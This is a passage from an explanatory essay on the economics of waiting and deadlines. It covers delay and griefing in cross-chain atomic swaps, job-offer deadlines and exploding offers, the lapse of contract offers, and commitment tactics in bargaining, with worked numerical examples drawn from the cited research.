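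The usual deadlines also suggest that most people don't discount delayed coins by 1 per cent an hour. Someone that impatient would value coins returned after 48 hours at 38 per cent less, and would be unlikely to agree to a contract that could hold them for so long. The deadlines seem to have more to do with safety. Xue and Herlihy recommend allowing about 12 hours for each party to make a move and for the other to notice it, so Alice's contract lasts 36 hours.

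### Who pays for the wait

So far, the party that waits has also borne the cost of waiting. In a swap, who bears it depends on who has already locked coins. While Bob is deciding whether to lock his, only Alice's are in a contract. He can still lend or stake his own, or sell them to someone else.

Suppose Bob takes 20 hours to decide, and Alice has locked £100,000. At 5 per cent a year, his delay costs her about £11. At 1 per cent an hour, it costs her about £18,000. Bob has no more reason to hurry in the second case, because he doesn't pay any of this. Getting his own gain from the trade later costs him little, and Alice can't threaten to leave, since she has to wait for her refund. He can therefore keep watching prices until he risks leaving too little time to complete the swap safely.

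Once Bob has locked his coins, Alice can wait. She now bears part of the cost of waiting, because she could already have had his coins, but Bob also has to wait for hers. Suppose both lose 1 per cent an hour and she waits 4 hours, the best time for her in the first case in the table. She gains an option worth 8 per cent and loses 4 per cent by waiting. Bob loses 8 per cent by giving her the option and another 4 per cent by waiting, a total of 12 per cent.

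Together they lose 8 per cent. The option only moves money from Bob to Alice, while the delay is a loss to both, so before the swap starts they share an interest in a short timetable, as Xu and colleagues say. After it starts, the party whose turn it is can ignore the other's costs.

At ordinary interest rates, lock-up cost also explains little of why the two parties would agree on a short timetable. Shortening Alice's contract from 48 hours to 12 would save her about £20 on £100,000 if the swap failed. The other party would lose time to choose, which is worth far more than that.

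### Griefing and sore losers

A party can also use delay to hurt the other. In swaps, *griefing* means leaving the other party's coins locked in a contract until the deadline. *4-Swap* (Singh and Mandal, 2025) defines it without regard to motive. Bob griefs Alice if he never locks his coins after she has locked hers, and Alice griefs Bob if she never reveals the secret after both have locked.

Mazumdar (2022), in *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps*, measures the loss as the amount locked multiplied by the time it is locked. With £100,000 on each side and a cost of 5 per cent a year, a 48-hour lock costs Alice £27 and a 24-hour lock costs Bob £14. Alice may also have to pay a fee to recover her coins.

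The two kinds of griefing cost the attacker different amounts. If Alice refuses to reveal the secret, her own coins stay in the contract for 48 hours, so she loses about twice as much as Bob. Bob loses nothing by failing to lock his coins, so a malicious rival in his position could accept one swap after another from the same dealer and keep most of her stock out of use. At 50 per cent a year, each 48-hour lock of £100,000 would cost the dealer about £270.

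Xue and Herlihy are more concerned with what they call a *sore loser*, a party that leaves because the price has moved against it. Such a party may not intend any harm. Bob may have meant to trade when Alice locked her coins, but then his own coins became more valuable.

Suppose he withdraws after 20 hours because his coins have risen by 5 per cent against hers. She still wants to swap, but has to wait another 28 hours for her refund. The lost interest is only about £16. But if she has no other money to buy with, she also has to accept whatever the exchange rate is by then. At 60 per cent volatility, the rate's standard deviation over 28 hours is 3.4 per cent, or about £3,400 on her £100,000. The rate is as likely to move in her favour as against her, so she bears this risk without losing money on average. If she does have other money, she can buy the coins elsewhere at once, and the lock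 costs her little more than the interest.

The cost of having coins locked is different from the value of the other party's option. Xue and Herlihy want a party that leaves to compensate the other for being unable to use its coins, and they suggest calculating the payment with an option-pricing formula. For a 48-hour lock on £100,000, the interest at 5 per cent is £27, while the square-root rule gives an option value of about £1,800. A payment of £27 would make up for the lost interest but would hardly discourage anyone from leaving.

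### When the refund comes later than the coins

Impatience also makes Alice more inclined, at her last decision, to take Bob's coin than to wait for a refund. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the refund takes 3 hours longer to reach her than the coin would, so it becomes less attractive the more impatient she is.

The 3-hour difference lowers her cut-off price, below which she withdraws, by about 3 per cent (a factor of e^(−0.03)). With an agreed rate of 2, it falls from 1.53 to 1.48. If Bob always locked his coins, the chance of the price being below her cut-off at hour 7 would fall from about 17 to 15 per cent. Discounting therefore makes her slightly more likely to complete the swap once it reaches her.

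The effect is much larger if the refund takes longer. Mazumdar adapts the same model to contracts of 48 and 24 hours. Alice then waits 45 hours longer for a refund than for Bob's coins, so at 1 per cent an hour her cut-off falls by 36 per cent, from about 1.5 to about 1. She would complete the swap even if Bob's coins had lost nearly half their value. At 5 per cent a year, the same 45 hours lower her cut-off by less than 0.03 per cent.

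This probably helps explain why Mazumdar reports success rates of at least 90 per cent in two settings without delay, but about 60 per cent in another. The exact levels are hard to interpret because the printed formula includes a one-half chance that each party is malicious, which would limit the success rate to 25 per cent. The figures presumably apply to two parties who both want to trade.

Mazumdar finds that the success rate falls when either party delays, and that after a long enough delay Alice would not start the swap at all. Mazumdar concludes that a party may do better to stay out than to keep its coins locked for a full day. That conclusion fits the assumed discount rates of 0.5 to 1 per cent an hour, at which a day's delay costs 11 to 21 per cent. At ordinary interest rates, a party would need another reason to stay out, such as the risk that prices will move while it waits.

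Because refunds come only at the deadline, Alice also gains nothing by deciding early to withdraw. Waiting leaves her worse off only if she ends up completing the swap, so if the swap looks unattractive now, she may as well wait in case the price recovers.

Impatience can still prevent swaps, because it makes starting them less attractive. Suppose prices never move in the model of Xu and colleagues, so that neither party has any reason to withdraw later. With their starting price of 2 and success premiums of 30 per cent, any exchange rate from 1.54 to 2.60 would suit both parties if they did not discount future payoffs. At a discount rate of 1 per cent an hour, the range shrinks to between 1.67 and 2.33. At 3 per cent an hour, Alice would pay at most 1.87 and Bob would want at least 1.96, so they could not agree on an exchange rate.

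### When to use an option early

Holders of American call options face a similar choice between acting now and waiting. The standard rule is that if the share pays no dividend, the option is worth more kept than exercised early. By waiting, the holder earns interest on the money she would have paid for the share, and she can still refuse to buy if its price falls.

A dividend can make it better to exercise a call early, because the dividend goes to the owner of the share and not to the holder of the call. In the SEC's example, exercising the call would bring $10, while keeping it would be worth $10.20. If the company were about to pay an unexpected dividend of $1, the holder would do better to exercise the call first. A dividend of 5 cents would not make up for the 20 cents lost by exercising.

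In a swap, income from staking or lending acts like a dividend, a comparison Xu and colleagues make when suggesting ways to extend their model. They also suggest giving the two currencies different interest rates, as in the Garman–Kohlhagen model for pricing options on ordinary currencies.

Alice has less reason to wait than the holder of an ordinary call option, because her payment is already in the contract and she earns no interest on it while she decides. She should wait as long as the right to withdraw is worth more than the income she could earn from Bob's coins.

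Suppose she has one day to decide whether to take coins that pay 6.25 per cent a year and have a volatility of 60 per cent. If we ignore the delay in her refund, the day's income is about 0.017 per cent of the coins' value. Under the same assumptions as the square-root rule, the right to withdraw is worth more than that, and she should wait, unless the coins she would get are already worth nearly 7 per cent more to her than the coins she would give up.

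If the success premium is 30 per cent, as Xu and colleagues assume, she should complete the swap at once. She would want to withdraw only if the coins lost about 23 per cent of their price in a day, which is more than seven times the standard deviation. Her right to withdraw is therefore worth practically nothing, and losing even a few pounds of income is reason enough not to wait.

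## How long to leave an offer open

Two people planning a swap have to agree on its deadlines, but an employer usually decides alone how long a candidate has to answer a job offer. While the offer stands, the candidate holds an option, much like a buyer with time to answer, except that the candidate is waiting for other offers instead of price changes. If the offer expires, both sides can keep looking elsewhere.

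*Ultimatum Deadlines* (Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2009) studies a proposer who decides only when the offer expires, while the responder searches for alternatives. The search has to end by a fixed date. The paper shows that the responder has a *shortest acceptable deadline*. He rejects an offer that expires sooner and keeps searching, but accepts one that expires later if he has found nothing better.

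Suppose a firm offers a candidate a job that is worth 60 to him. The hiring season has ten weeks left. Each week there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival offers him a job worth 100, which he takes at once. If he ends the season without a job, he gets nothing. With k weeks left and no offer in hand, his search is worth

100 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

With ten weeks left this is 65.1, and with nine weeks left it is 61.3, so he would refuse the firm's offer if he had to answer immediately at either point. With eight weeks left it is 57.0, so he accepts. His shortest acceptable deadline is therefore two weeks.

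If the firm knows all this, it gives him two weeks. It has no chance of hiring him with a shorter deadline, but with two weeks it has an 81 per cent chance, which is the probability that he has heard nothing from a rival. A third week would reduce the chance to 73 per cent, and a deadline at the end of the season to 35 per cent.

A firm that is unsure how much a candidate values the job should usually allow more time. Suppose the job is equally likely to be worth 60 or 50 to him, and that at 50 he would refuse a deadline shorter than four weeks. With a two-week deadline, the firm can hire him only if he values the job at 60, and its chance of hiring him is 40.5 per cent. With four weeks, the chance is 65.6 per cent. If the firm planned for the average value of 55, it would choose three weeks and have a chance of only 36 per cent, because he would still refuse at 50, and at 60 he would have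 an extra week to find something better.

A deadline one week too short loses the candidate for certain, while each unnecessary week loses only a tenth of the remaining chance. But if the firm is very uncertain how much the candidate values the job, a deadline long enough to prevent a refusal is too long. A candidate to whom the job is worth only 15 would need nine weeks. If the firm thought values of 60 and 15 equally likely, a nine-week deadline would give it a 38.7 per cent chance, so it would do better to allow two weeks and accept that the less keen type will refuse.

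Tang and colleagues also had people play the game. On average, the responders' shortest acceptable deadline was the one that maximised their expected payoff, but proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. Tang and colleagues advise an uncertain proposer to allow more time than would be best without the uncertainty.

### When a long deadline keeps rivals away

Extra time gives the candidate more chances to leave, and it can also make him more selective. Suppose a week has passed and an unexpected rival offers him a job. If he has no other offer, he takes any job worth more than 61.3. If he can still accept the first firm's offer a week later, he wants more than 64. If that offer stays open until the end of the season, he wants more than 84.5, because he can wait for a job worth 100 and is sure of 60 if none comes.

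*Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives* (Zorc and Tsetlin, 2016) calls this effect *acceptance deterrence*. In its model, the proposer also chooses when to make the offer and can look for alternatives herself. She can therefore delay the offer and then demand an immediate answer (an *exploding offer*).

In the ten-week example, a firm has the same 81 per cent chance of hiring the candidate whether it makes an offer now and gives him two weeks to decide, or waits two weeks and then makes an exploding offer. If it waits, it can spend those two weeks looking for someone better. *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline*, Zorc and Tsetlin's INSEAD Knowledge summary of an early version of their work, recommends waiting and then making an exploding offer. An exploding offer made too early fails because the candidate has hardly begun his search.

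The summary includes one exception, when very good alternatives are likely to appear late. Suppose the firm's job is again worth 60 to the candidate. This month there is a 90 per cent chance that a local company will offer him a job worth 65 and want an immediate answer. Next month there is a 20 per cent chance that a bank will offer him a job worth 150.

He refuses an exploding offer now, because his search is worth 61.5. If the firm gives him until the end of this month, he takes the local company's job if he can get it, so the firm has only a 10 per cent chance of hiring him. The firm has the same chance if it waits a month and then makes an exploding offer. But if the firm's offer stays open until the end of next month, holding out for the bank is worth 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 60, or 78. He turns down the local company, and the firm hires him unless the bank makes an offer, so the firm's chance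 is 80 per cent.

Exploding offers do better when the candidate's prospects stay the same throughout his search, or when he can return to rival offers later. In the second case he loses nothing by leaving a rival offer waiting, so an open offer does little to keep him from taking the rival one. In an online appendix, Zorc and Tsetlin prove that exploding offers also remain best when the chance of a very good offer shrinks over time, provided the distribution of offers only slightly better than the proposer's stays the same. They admit that this condition is restrictive.

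In the appendix, the two sides can also bargain over the terms until the deadline. If the candidate's prospects worsen relative to the employer's, a later deadline gets the employer better terms but makes the candidate more likely to leave first. An employer may therefore have reason to drag out the talks even when an exploding offer would give the best chance of hiring him.

*The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers*, an account from Darden, Zorc's business school, applies the results to two situations employers face. If the employer will probably hear about a rival offer and be able to respond, it should wait and then make an exploding offer. This is common in small markets, such as the one for new assistant professors. If the candidate's prospects change over time, as they do for MBA students because industries recruit at different times of year, a longer deadline may be better.

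The first piece of advice seems to conflict with the article, where perfect information is given as a reason for long deadlines. The difference is probably whether the employer can respond before the candidate decides. An employer that learns only that the candidate has taken another job can stop waiting for him, so it loses less by leaving its offer open. If it hears about a rival offer while he is still deciding, it can make its own offer then.

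These calculations leave out resentment. Darden cites evidence that people who accept exploding offers tend to be less motivated and to leave sooner. Zorc and Tsetlin therefore recommend the shortest deadline that candidates consider socially acceptable, and suggest giving a reason for it, such as a project that has to start soon. A candidate may also need time to talk to his family, even if he has no other job prospects.

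### Paying for a quicker answer

An employer can also change the offer itself. In the ten-week example, the candidate would answer at once if the job were worth 65.1 to him instead of 60. With a later deadline, the firm could pay less. Suppose he cares only about pay, and the firm offers the least he would accept at its chosen deadline. The table shows the firm's average profit if his work is worth 120 or 80 to the firm.

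| Deadline | Lowest acceptable pay | Chance of hiring | Profit if work is worth 120 | Profit if work is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 65.1 | 100% | 54.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 weeks | 57.0 | 81% | 51.1 | 18.7 |
| 5 weeks | 41.0 | 59% | 46.7 | 23.1 |
| 8 weeks | 19.0 | 43% | 43.5 | 26.3 |

If the candidate's work is worth more to the firm than the rival job is worth to him, the firm should pay for an immediate answer. If it is worth less, the firm should make a low offer and leave it open. He will probably find the better job, but if he doesn't, the firm hires him cheaply.

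Hu and Tang (2021), in *Size Matters, So Does Duration*, find the same pattern in a more general model. When the market is bad for the candidate, the proposer should make an exploding offer, which can be smaller the worse the market is. In the example, if rival jobs were worth only 80, the exploding offer would fall from 65.1 to 52.1. When the market is good, a smaller offer with a longer deadline can be better, and as the market improves, the offer shrinks and the deadline lengthens.

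The example exaggerates how far this should go, because all its rival jobs are worth the same and the firm loses nothing by leaving the post empty. Few employers could offer a third of the usual salary and leave the offer open for two months without offending people.

An employer may also lose its second candidate while it waits for its preferred one to answer. *Acceptance Deadlines and Job Offer Design* (Li and Zhao, 2024) models this risk. In the model, the preferred candidate may receive a rival offer. Only he knows how good it would be, but he doesn't know whether it will come, and the longer he hears nothing, the less likely he thinks it is to come.

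Suppose a candidate values the employer's job at 60 and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will eventually make an offer, after two weeks on average. If the rival job would be worth 100 to him, he refuses an exploding offer, because waiting is worth 80. After almost two weeks without a rival offer, he puts the chance at 60 per cent, so waiting is worth only 60 and he is willing to accept. If the rival job would be worth only 70, waiting is worth 56 at the start, so he would accept an exploding offer. But if he had two weeks to decide, he would wait, and about half of the time he would leave for the rival. A longer deadline therefore helps the employer hire candidates with excellent prospects elsewhere, but it also makes the employer lose some whose prospects are only fairly good.

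Li and Zhao show that the employer should keep the option of extending its deadline. If the second candidate has gone by then, the employer has little to lose by giving the first one more time. Allowing requests for an extension benefits both sides, even when both know from the start that such requests are allowed. If the employer can also vary the pay, it can offer an early-acceptance bonus that shrinks over time. Candidates with better prospects then wait longer and give up more of the bonus. Hu and Tang similarly find that when only the candidate knows how often rival offers arrive, the best set of offers works like a signing bonus.

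Some consulting firms have reduced their signing bonuses every week until the candidate decided. Li and Zhao interpret gradual reductions as a sign that employers are competing for scarce candidates. In their model, an employer whose second candidate will always be available offers a bonus only for accepting at once.

### When every employer rushes

If one employer demands early answers, its rivals may have to make offers earlier too, before anyone knows which candidates are best. In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested this with small artificial job markets at Harvard Business School.

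Each market had five firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six applicants, with qualities from 1 to 6. A firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned the product of their qualities, so the best firm and the best applicant would earn 30 points each if they matched. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing. Firms could not compete by paying more. A market lasted nine periods. Applicants each received a random score from 1 to 10 in periods 1, 4 and 7, and their qualities were set by ranking their total scores. Firms saw everyone's scores, but applicants saw only their own.

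Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules. Under the first, firms could make exploding or open offers, and acceptance was final. Under the second, all offers were open, and an applicant could hold one at a time until period 9. Under the third, firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant could later break an agreement for a one-point penalty and take a better job. Each group played 20 markets in a row. Seven groups played under the first set of rules and six under each of the others.

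In the first five markets, the timing of hiring was similar under all three sets of rules. As participants gained experience, hiring moved later under the second and third sets but stayed early under the first. The table covers the last five markets.

| | Exploding offers, final acceptance | Open offers only | Applicants can change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lasting acceptance after one score | 71% | 0% | 30% |
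| First lasting acceptance after all three scores | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The loss in total earnings is larger than it looks, because matching people at random would already achieve 75 per cent of the maximum. Individual gains and losses were much larger. The best firm earned 16 per cent less under the first set of rules than with open offers, while the second-weakest firm earned 45 per cent more. The best applicants lost and a middling one gained. Rushing helped weaker firms hire applicants who later turned out to be very good, which explains why participants in such markets can find it hard to agree on reform.

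Niederle and Roth left one group out of the earnings figures because one of its applicants never accepted an offer. Including that group weakens the evidence that letting applicants change their minds raises total earnings (p = 0.07 instead of 0.01). The finding about timing holds with or without the group.

Late, efficient hiring is an equilibrium under all three sets of rules, but it is fragile under the first. If a few applicants dislike refusing an offer when they have no other, weak firms can secure them early. Strong firms then risk losing the best applicants, so they make early offers too. In the last five markets under the first set of rules, the two best firms waited for all three scores in only about 20 per cent of their hires, compared with 88 to 90 per cent under the other two sets. An applicant who refuses an early offer has to hope that he will rank highly and good firms will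 still have places.

If offers stay open, or applicants can change their minds, a firm gains little by moving early, because a good applicant will hold its offer and leave when a better one comes. In the third treatment, most firms still made exploding offers, but applicants could accept them without giving up the chance of other offers.

American gastroenterologists faced this problem when hiring trainees. Programmes had been making exploding offers almost two years before the jobs began. The profession wanted to bring back a central match, in which applicants and programmes rank one another and a clearinghouse assigns the places, but programme directors feared that competitors would hire the best people first. After hearing about the experiment, the professional organisations adopted a rule that let applicants who had accepted an early offer resign and enter the match. In June 2006, 121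 of the 154 eligible programmes took part and filled 98 per cent of the places they offered through it. The match and the rule were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated from this result.

Federal judges had less success when most appellate judges agreed in 2002 to hire their clerks later. Many started before the agreed time, and more of their offers expired immediately. Law students almost never back out after accepting a judge's offer, so giving them the right to do so would probably have made little difference.

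An employer that leaves an offer open may have too little time to make another if the applicant refuses. The experiment was designed to avoid this problem by giving firms three periods after the last score. American hospitals tried leaving offers open in the 1940s, but a hospital could not hire more doctors than it had places, so it had to wait for each answer before making the next offer. Many ran out of time, and a central match eventually replaced the system. Exploding offers do not always lead to hiring too early. Economics departments often set short deadlines for new PhDs, but for years most of that market has opened at the profession's winter meetings.

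### Offers with no stated deadline

In American law, an offer with no stated deadline lapses after a reasonable time, which depends partly on how fast prices move. In *Minnesota Linseed Oil Co. v. Collier White Lead Co.* (1876), a seller in Minneapolis telegraphed an offer of linseed oil at 58 cents a gallon. The offer reached the buyer in St Louis between eight and nine on a Monday morning. The buyer telegraphed its acceptance at 8.53 on Tuesday, and the seller tried to withdraw later that day.

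The judge held that the acceptance took effect when the buyer handed it in at the telegraph office, so the withdrawal came too late. But he also held that the buyer had taken too long to accept. The price had recently been moving between 55 and 75 cents, and a day's delay gave the buyer "an opportunity to take advantage of a change in the market". The buyer said the price had since been at least 70 cents. At 70 cents, enforcing the deal for all 12,450 gallons would have gained the buyer $1,494.

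Section 41 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, states the general rule. A textbook from Open Textbooks explains that the time for accepting is usually shorter when the seller's risk is greater. In its example, Gary is offered volatile oil shares an hour before the market closes and accepts the next morning, after the price has jumped. He is too late if the offer was at a fixed price, but it may still be open if it was at the market price on delivery, because his delay then cannot cost the seller anything.

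An offer made in conversation normally needs an immediate answer, according to Trans-Lex's *Lapse of an offer* (2019), a statement of principles for international trade. Under the Restatement, someone who receives an offer by post has at least until the end of that day to answer. In other cases the parties may not know the deadline until a court decides it. In *Modern Pool Products, Inc*, the court treated what counts as a reasonable time as a question for trial. It accepted, though, that a delay can be so long that no trial is needed, and cited a case in which an answer had taken 101 days.

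A seller's promise to leave an offer open usually binds her only if the buyer has paid for that promise. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, explains that most courts require more than a document that merely mentions a payment of $10.

A merchant's firm offer is binding without payment. Under Maine's version of the rule, *§2-205. Firm offers*, it binds the merchant for the time it states, or for a reasonable time if it states none, up to three months. For an ordinary offer, a reasonable time only limits how late the buyer can accept, while for a firm offer it also determines how long the seller must bear the risk of price changes.

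Under the square-root rule, the right to buy at today's price for three months is worth about 2 per cent of that price if volatility is 10 per cent a year, and about 12 per cent if volatility is 60 per cent. A merchant selling something as volatile as the Minnesota company's oil would do well to set a very short deadline or not promise to keep the offer open.

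## Committing early or waiting

An option to withdraw is valuable because its holder can wait for news before deciding. But the other side may hold out, knowing that a party who can still give way might do so. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can therefore gain by making their own retreat impossible.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. He announces that he won't go above $16,000, but she has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, she accepts. A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, since he would still pay up to $17,000.

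Schelling points out that the seller could defeat this plan by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. But if the buyer bets with many people, negotiating with them all may cost the seller too much.

Real bargainers have other ways to commit themselves. A board that can't meet again for months may authorize a buyer's agent to pay no more than $16,000. Needing a board's approval hurt the buyer in the earlier house sale, but here it helps him because the board has set its limit in advance, and the seller must accept that price or lose the sale. Union leaders can do something similar by persuading their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2. The employer then knows that the leaders may lose their posts if they accept $1.60.

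An early commitment works only if the other side learns of it before making its own. If a buyer and seller bargain by letter and each signs a binding demand before receiving the other's, there may be no sale. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing.

Schelling compares commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which party could still have prevented an accident. A buyer who commits to an offer leaves the last choice to the seller. She may have a long time to decide, but he will not improve his offer while she waits. The tactic is riskier if he must choose his demand before he knows how much there is to divide.

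### Committing before the surplus is known

Suppose two parties will share a surplus of either 8 or 12, with equal probability. Each can commit to a demand now or wait until they know the size. If both wait, they split the surplus equally and get 5 each on average. If one commits to 8 and the other waits, the first always gets 8, while the second gets either nothing or 4. If both commit to 8, neither gets anything, because their demands add up to more than even the larger surplus.

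| First party's choice | Second party waits | Second party commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 each | 2 for the first, 8 for the second |
| Commit to 8 | 8 for the first, 2 for the second | nothing for either |

A party should commit if it expects the other to wait, because 8 is better than 5, and wait if it expects the other to commit to 8, because 2 is better than nothing. A smaller counter-demand doesn't help. For example, a demand for 4 succeeds only if the surplus is 12, so it brings 2 on average, the same as waiting.

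Each party therefore wants to commit first and let the other see it. If they choose at the same time, and can only wait or demand 8, there is also an equilibrium in which each commits with 60 per cent probability. Both commit 36 per cent of the time, and then neither gets anything. Each gets 3.2 on average, compared with the 5 each would have had if neither had been able to commit.

In *Preemption or Wait and See?*, Güth and Ritzberger (1999) concluded that commitment is dominant, meaning best whatever the other party does, when uncertainty is small enough. This does not hold in the example, where waiting is the better reply to a demand for 8. The later version, *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002), written with Eric van Damme, fits the example better. It finds two robust equilibria when uncertainty is small, and in each of them one party takes almost the whole surplus. In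 the example, the committed party gets 8 out of an average of 10. If the surplus could only be 9.9 or 10.1, the committed party would get 9.9.

The paper also considers parties who can commit only to making the first offer, not to a demand. The outcome is then close to the more balanced Nash bargaining solution, which gives two similar parties about half each.

With more uncertainty, the result depends on how likely each size of surplus is and how much the parties dislike risk. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and the other party waits. The best demand is 10, which the surplus covers half of the time, so it brings 5 on average. Waiting also brings 5 on average, but a party who dislikes risk prefers it because committing brings either 10 or nothing, while waiting brings something in between.

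If small surpluses are common and very large ones rare, waiting can be better even for a party who doesn't mind risk. Under an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the best demand is again 10, but it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time, so it brings 3.7 on average, compared with 5 from waiting.

### When both parties try to commit

So far, every attempt to commit has succeeded. In 1982 Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's idea, in which an attempt can fail. Topi Miettinen describes the model in a survey for *Bargaining* (2022), edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. Both parties announce demands and then decide whether to back down. The cost of backing down is random, and occasionally so high that a party can't do it. If such high costs are unlikely enough, in the only equilibrium both parties make aggressive demands that cannot both be met. Usually they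 can back down, but sometimes neither can, and they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007) assumes that commitments are irrevocable and cost a little to make. The only symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement. In two other equilibria, one party gets everything. No equilibrium has a fair compromise. Suppose two parties would split a surplus of 10 equally if neither committed. Neither would commit to 5, because the commitment would cost something and bring no more than the party would get anyway. But a party who expects no commitment from the other has good reason to commit to demanding all 10.

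Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 article adds the possibility that an attempt to commit fails. Suppose each attempt to commit to 10 succeeds 90 per cent of the time and costs almost nothing. If the other party makes an attempt, a party who stays flexible gets 5 when that attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, an average of 0.5. A party who also makes an attempt gets 10 if it alone succeeds (a 9 per cent chance) and 5 if both fail (a 1 per cent chance), an average of 0.95. If the other party stays flexible, an attempt brings an average of 9.5 instead of 5, so an attempt is worthwhile in either case.

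Both parties therefore try to take everything, and 81 per cent of the time they both succeed in committing and get nothing. If attempts succeeded only half the time, the chance of disagreement would fall to 25 per cent and each party would get 3.75 on average. Yet conflict is harder to avoid with a small chance of failure than with none. If success were certain, a party who expected the other to demand 10 would have no reason to pay for an attempt of its own, and the two could reach an agreement, though a very unequal one.

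The conflict disappears if the parties try to commit in turn and the second can see the first party's demand. Miettinen's survey credits this result to papers by Duozhe Li in 2011 and by Chung and Wood in 2019. The first party leaves the second just enough to discourage it from trying to commit too. In the example with a 90 per cent chance of success, the first party demands about 9.4. The second party doesn't know whether this commitment has succeeded, but it gets about 1 on average by staying flexible and could not do better by demanding all 10. The first party gets about 9 on average, so none of the 10 is lost.

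However, the second party has to see the exact demand. If it sees the demand only imprecisely, the conflict returns. Ordinary negotiations often lie somewhere in between. An employer may notice that union leaders are stirring up their members without knowing the smallest pay rise the leaders can now accept.

### Commitments that wear off

Few commitments last forever. A board meets again, and angry union members eventually need their wages. In another model, published by Ellingsen and Miettinen in 2014, commitments end at random times. The parties then lose time instead of the whole surplus and divide what remains more equally.

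Miettinen sees some support for this in a study of American labour disputes by Nicholas Kiefer (1988). The chance that a dispute would end soon was about the same however long it had lasted. One would expect this if disputes end when a commitment happens to lapse. Models in which a party holds out to prove something about itself tend to predict that the chance rises over time. Another study found that the chance of settlement did rise for British health insurance claims, so commitment is unlikely to explain every long dispute.

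Commitments that last only one round need not cause delay. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) adds a step to Rubinstein's game. Before each offer, both players simultaneously commit to a minimum share for that round. Each commitment has a small cost, which is higher for a larger share.

The player about to make an offer has no use for a commitment. After seeing the other's minimum, she offers exactly that and keeps the rest, as long as this is better for her than waiting for the next round. A commitment of her own would cost something without changing the deal. The responder knows this and demands the most that she would be willing to give up. They agree at once, but the responder now gets the larger share. With many possible rounds, negligible commitment costs and a discount factor δ for both players, the proposer gets close to

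δ / (1 + δ)

and the responder gets the remaining 1/(1 + δ). In the house sale with δ = 0.9 and the seller making the first offer, this would lower the price from £60,526 to £59,474.

In *Disagreement and Authority*, simultaneous commitments often destroy the surplus, while here they only change who gets the larger share. One reason for the difference is that a commitment here binds for only one round, so the players can start again after a failure. The other is that both players know who will make the next offer, so only one of them gains by committing.

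Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the one-round case in an experiment. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. When only the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum, a purely selfish responder would have demanded 10 euros, but responders committed to roughly half. They were less greedy than proposers in the ordinary version without commitments, where the proposer has the same kind of advantage in theory.

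When both players could commit, the proposers also committed, again to about half, although in theory they had nothing to gain from it. In late rounds, players in both versions with commitments divided almost all the available money, while players without commitments still lost some of it to rejected offers.

Commitments therefore seem to have helped these players settle on an equal split. However, they were dividing 12 euros, which has an obvious midpoint, and commitments in the experiment never failed. Two people who disagree about what a house is worth may also disagree about what an equal split would be.

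### When retreat has a price

A bargainer who has made a public demand can often back down, but loses face or authority by doing so. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the cost of backing down depends on how far the bargainer retreats. Both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each decides whether to stand firm or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stand firm, they make new demands in the next round.

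A very greedy demand strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose the surplus is 10 and a party loses 1 for every 1 by which it reduces its demand. If the first party demands 6 and the second 5, the second would get 4 by backing down and lose 1 for doing so, leaving it with 3. It will back down if the first party stands firm and it expects less than 3 from further bargaining. If the first party instead demands all 10, backing down would leave the second party with nothing from the surplus and a loss of 5, so it is certain to stand firm.

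Let player i pay kᵢ for each unit of retreat, and let zᵢ be the player's share of the surplus. Dutta first considers players who know each other well and would never follow a plan if another plan they expect to use at some point is better for both. They agree immediately, on a division that satisfies

(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + k₂)/k₁.

If the players are equally patient and both costs are 1, the first player gets between a third and two thirds of the surplus. If both costs are 9, the range narrows to between 47 and 53 per cent. If the first player's cost is 20 and the second's is 10, the first player gets between 65 and 68 per cent. A player who finds it harder to retreat does better, as Schelling argued, and so does a more patient player.

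Players who don't know each other may take longer to agree. They can start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. If each expects the other to demand almost everything now and a reasonable share three rounds later, neither gains much by making a reasonable demand now, because the other's demand leaves so little.

The delay is limited because the longer the players expect to wait, the more willing they are to back down now. If the wait is long enough, one of them can lower a demand slightly and get the other to concede at once. Dutta calculates a limit for players whose behaviour depends only on the date and the current demands. With discount factors of 0.9, the limit is three rounds when the costs of retreat are 1 and 16 rounds when they are 9. After 16 rounds, the surplus has lost more than four fifths of its value. High costs of retreat make the division more predictable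 for familiar partners but let strangers hold out much longer.

A party that refuses to concede can also threaten to leave if the other doesn't accept its offer by a certain date. In the model in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Özyurt, 2015), some obstinate bargainers always carry out such threats, and rational bargainers can imitate them. If one of the two parties can choose a deadline, the only possible deal is efficient and favours that party. An employer who makes an exploding offer also limits the candidate's search for other jobs, but in this model a deadline helps the party that sets it even without search, because the other side can't be sure that the threat is a bluff.

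### Waiting for the next issue

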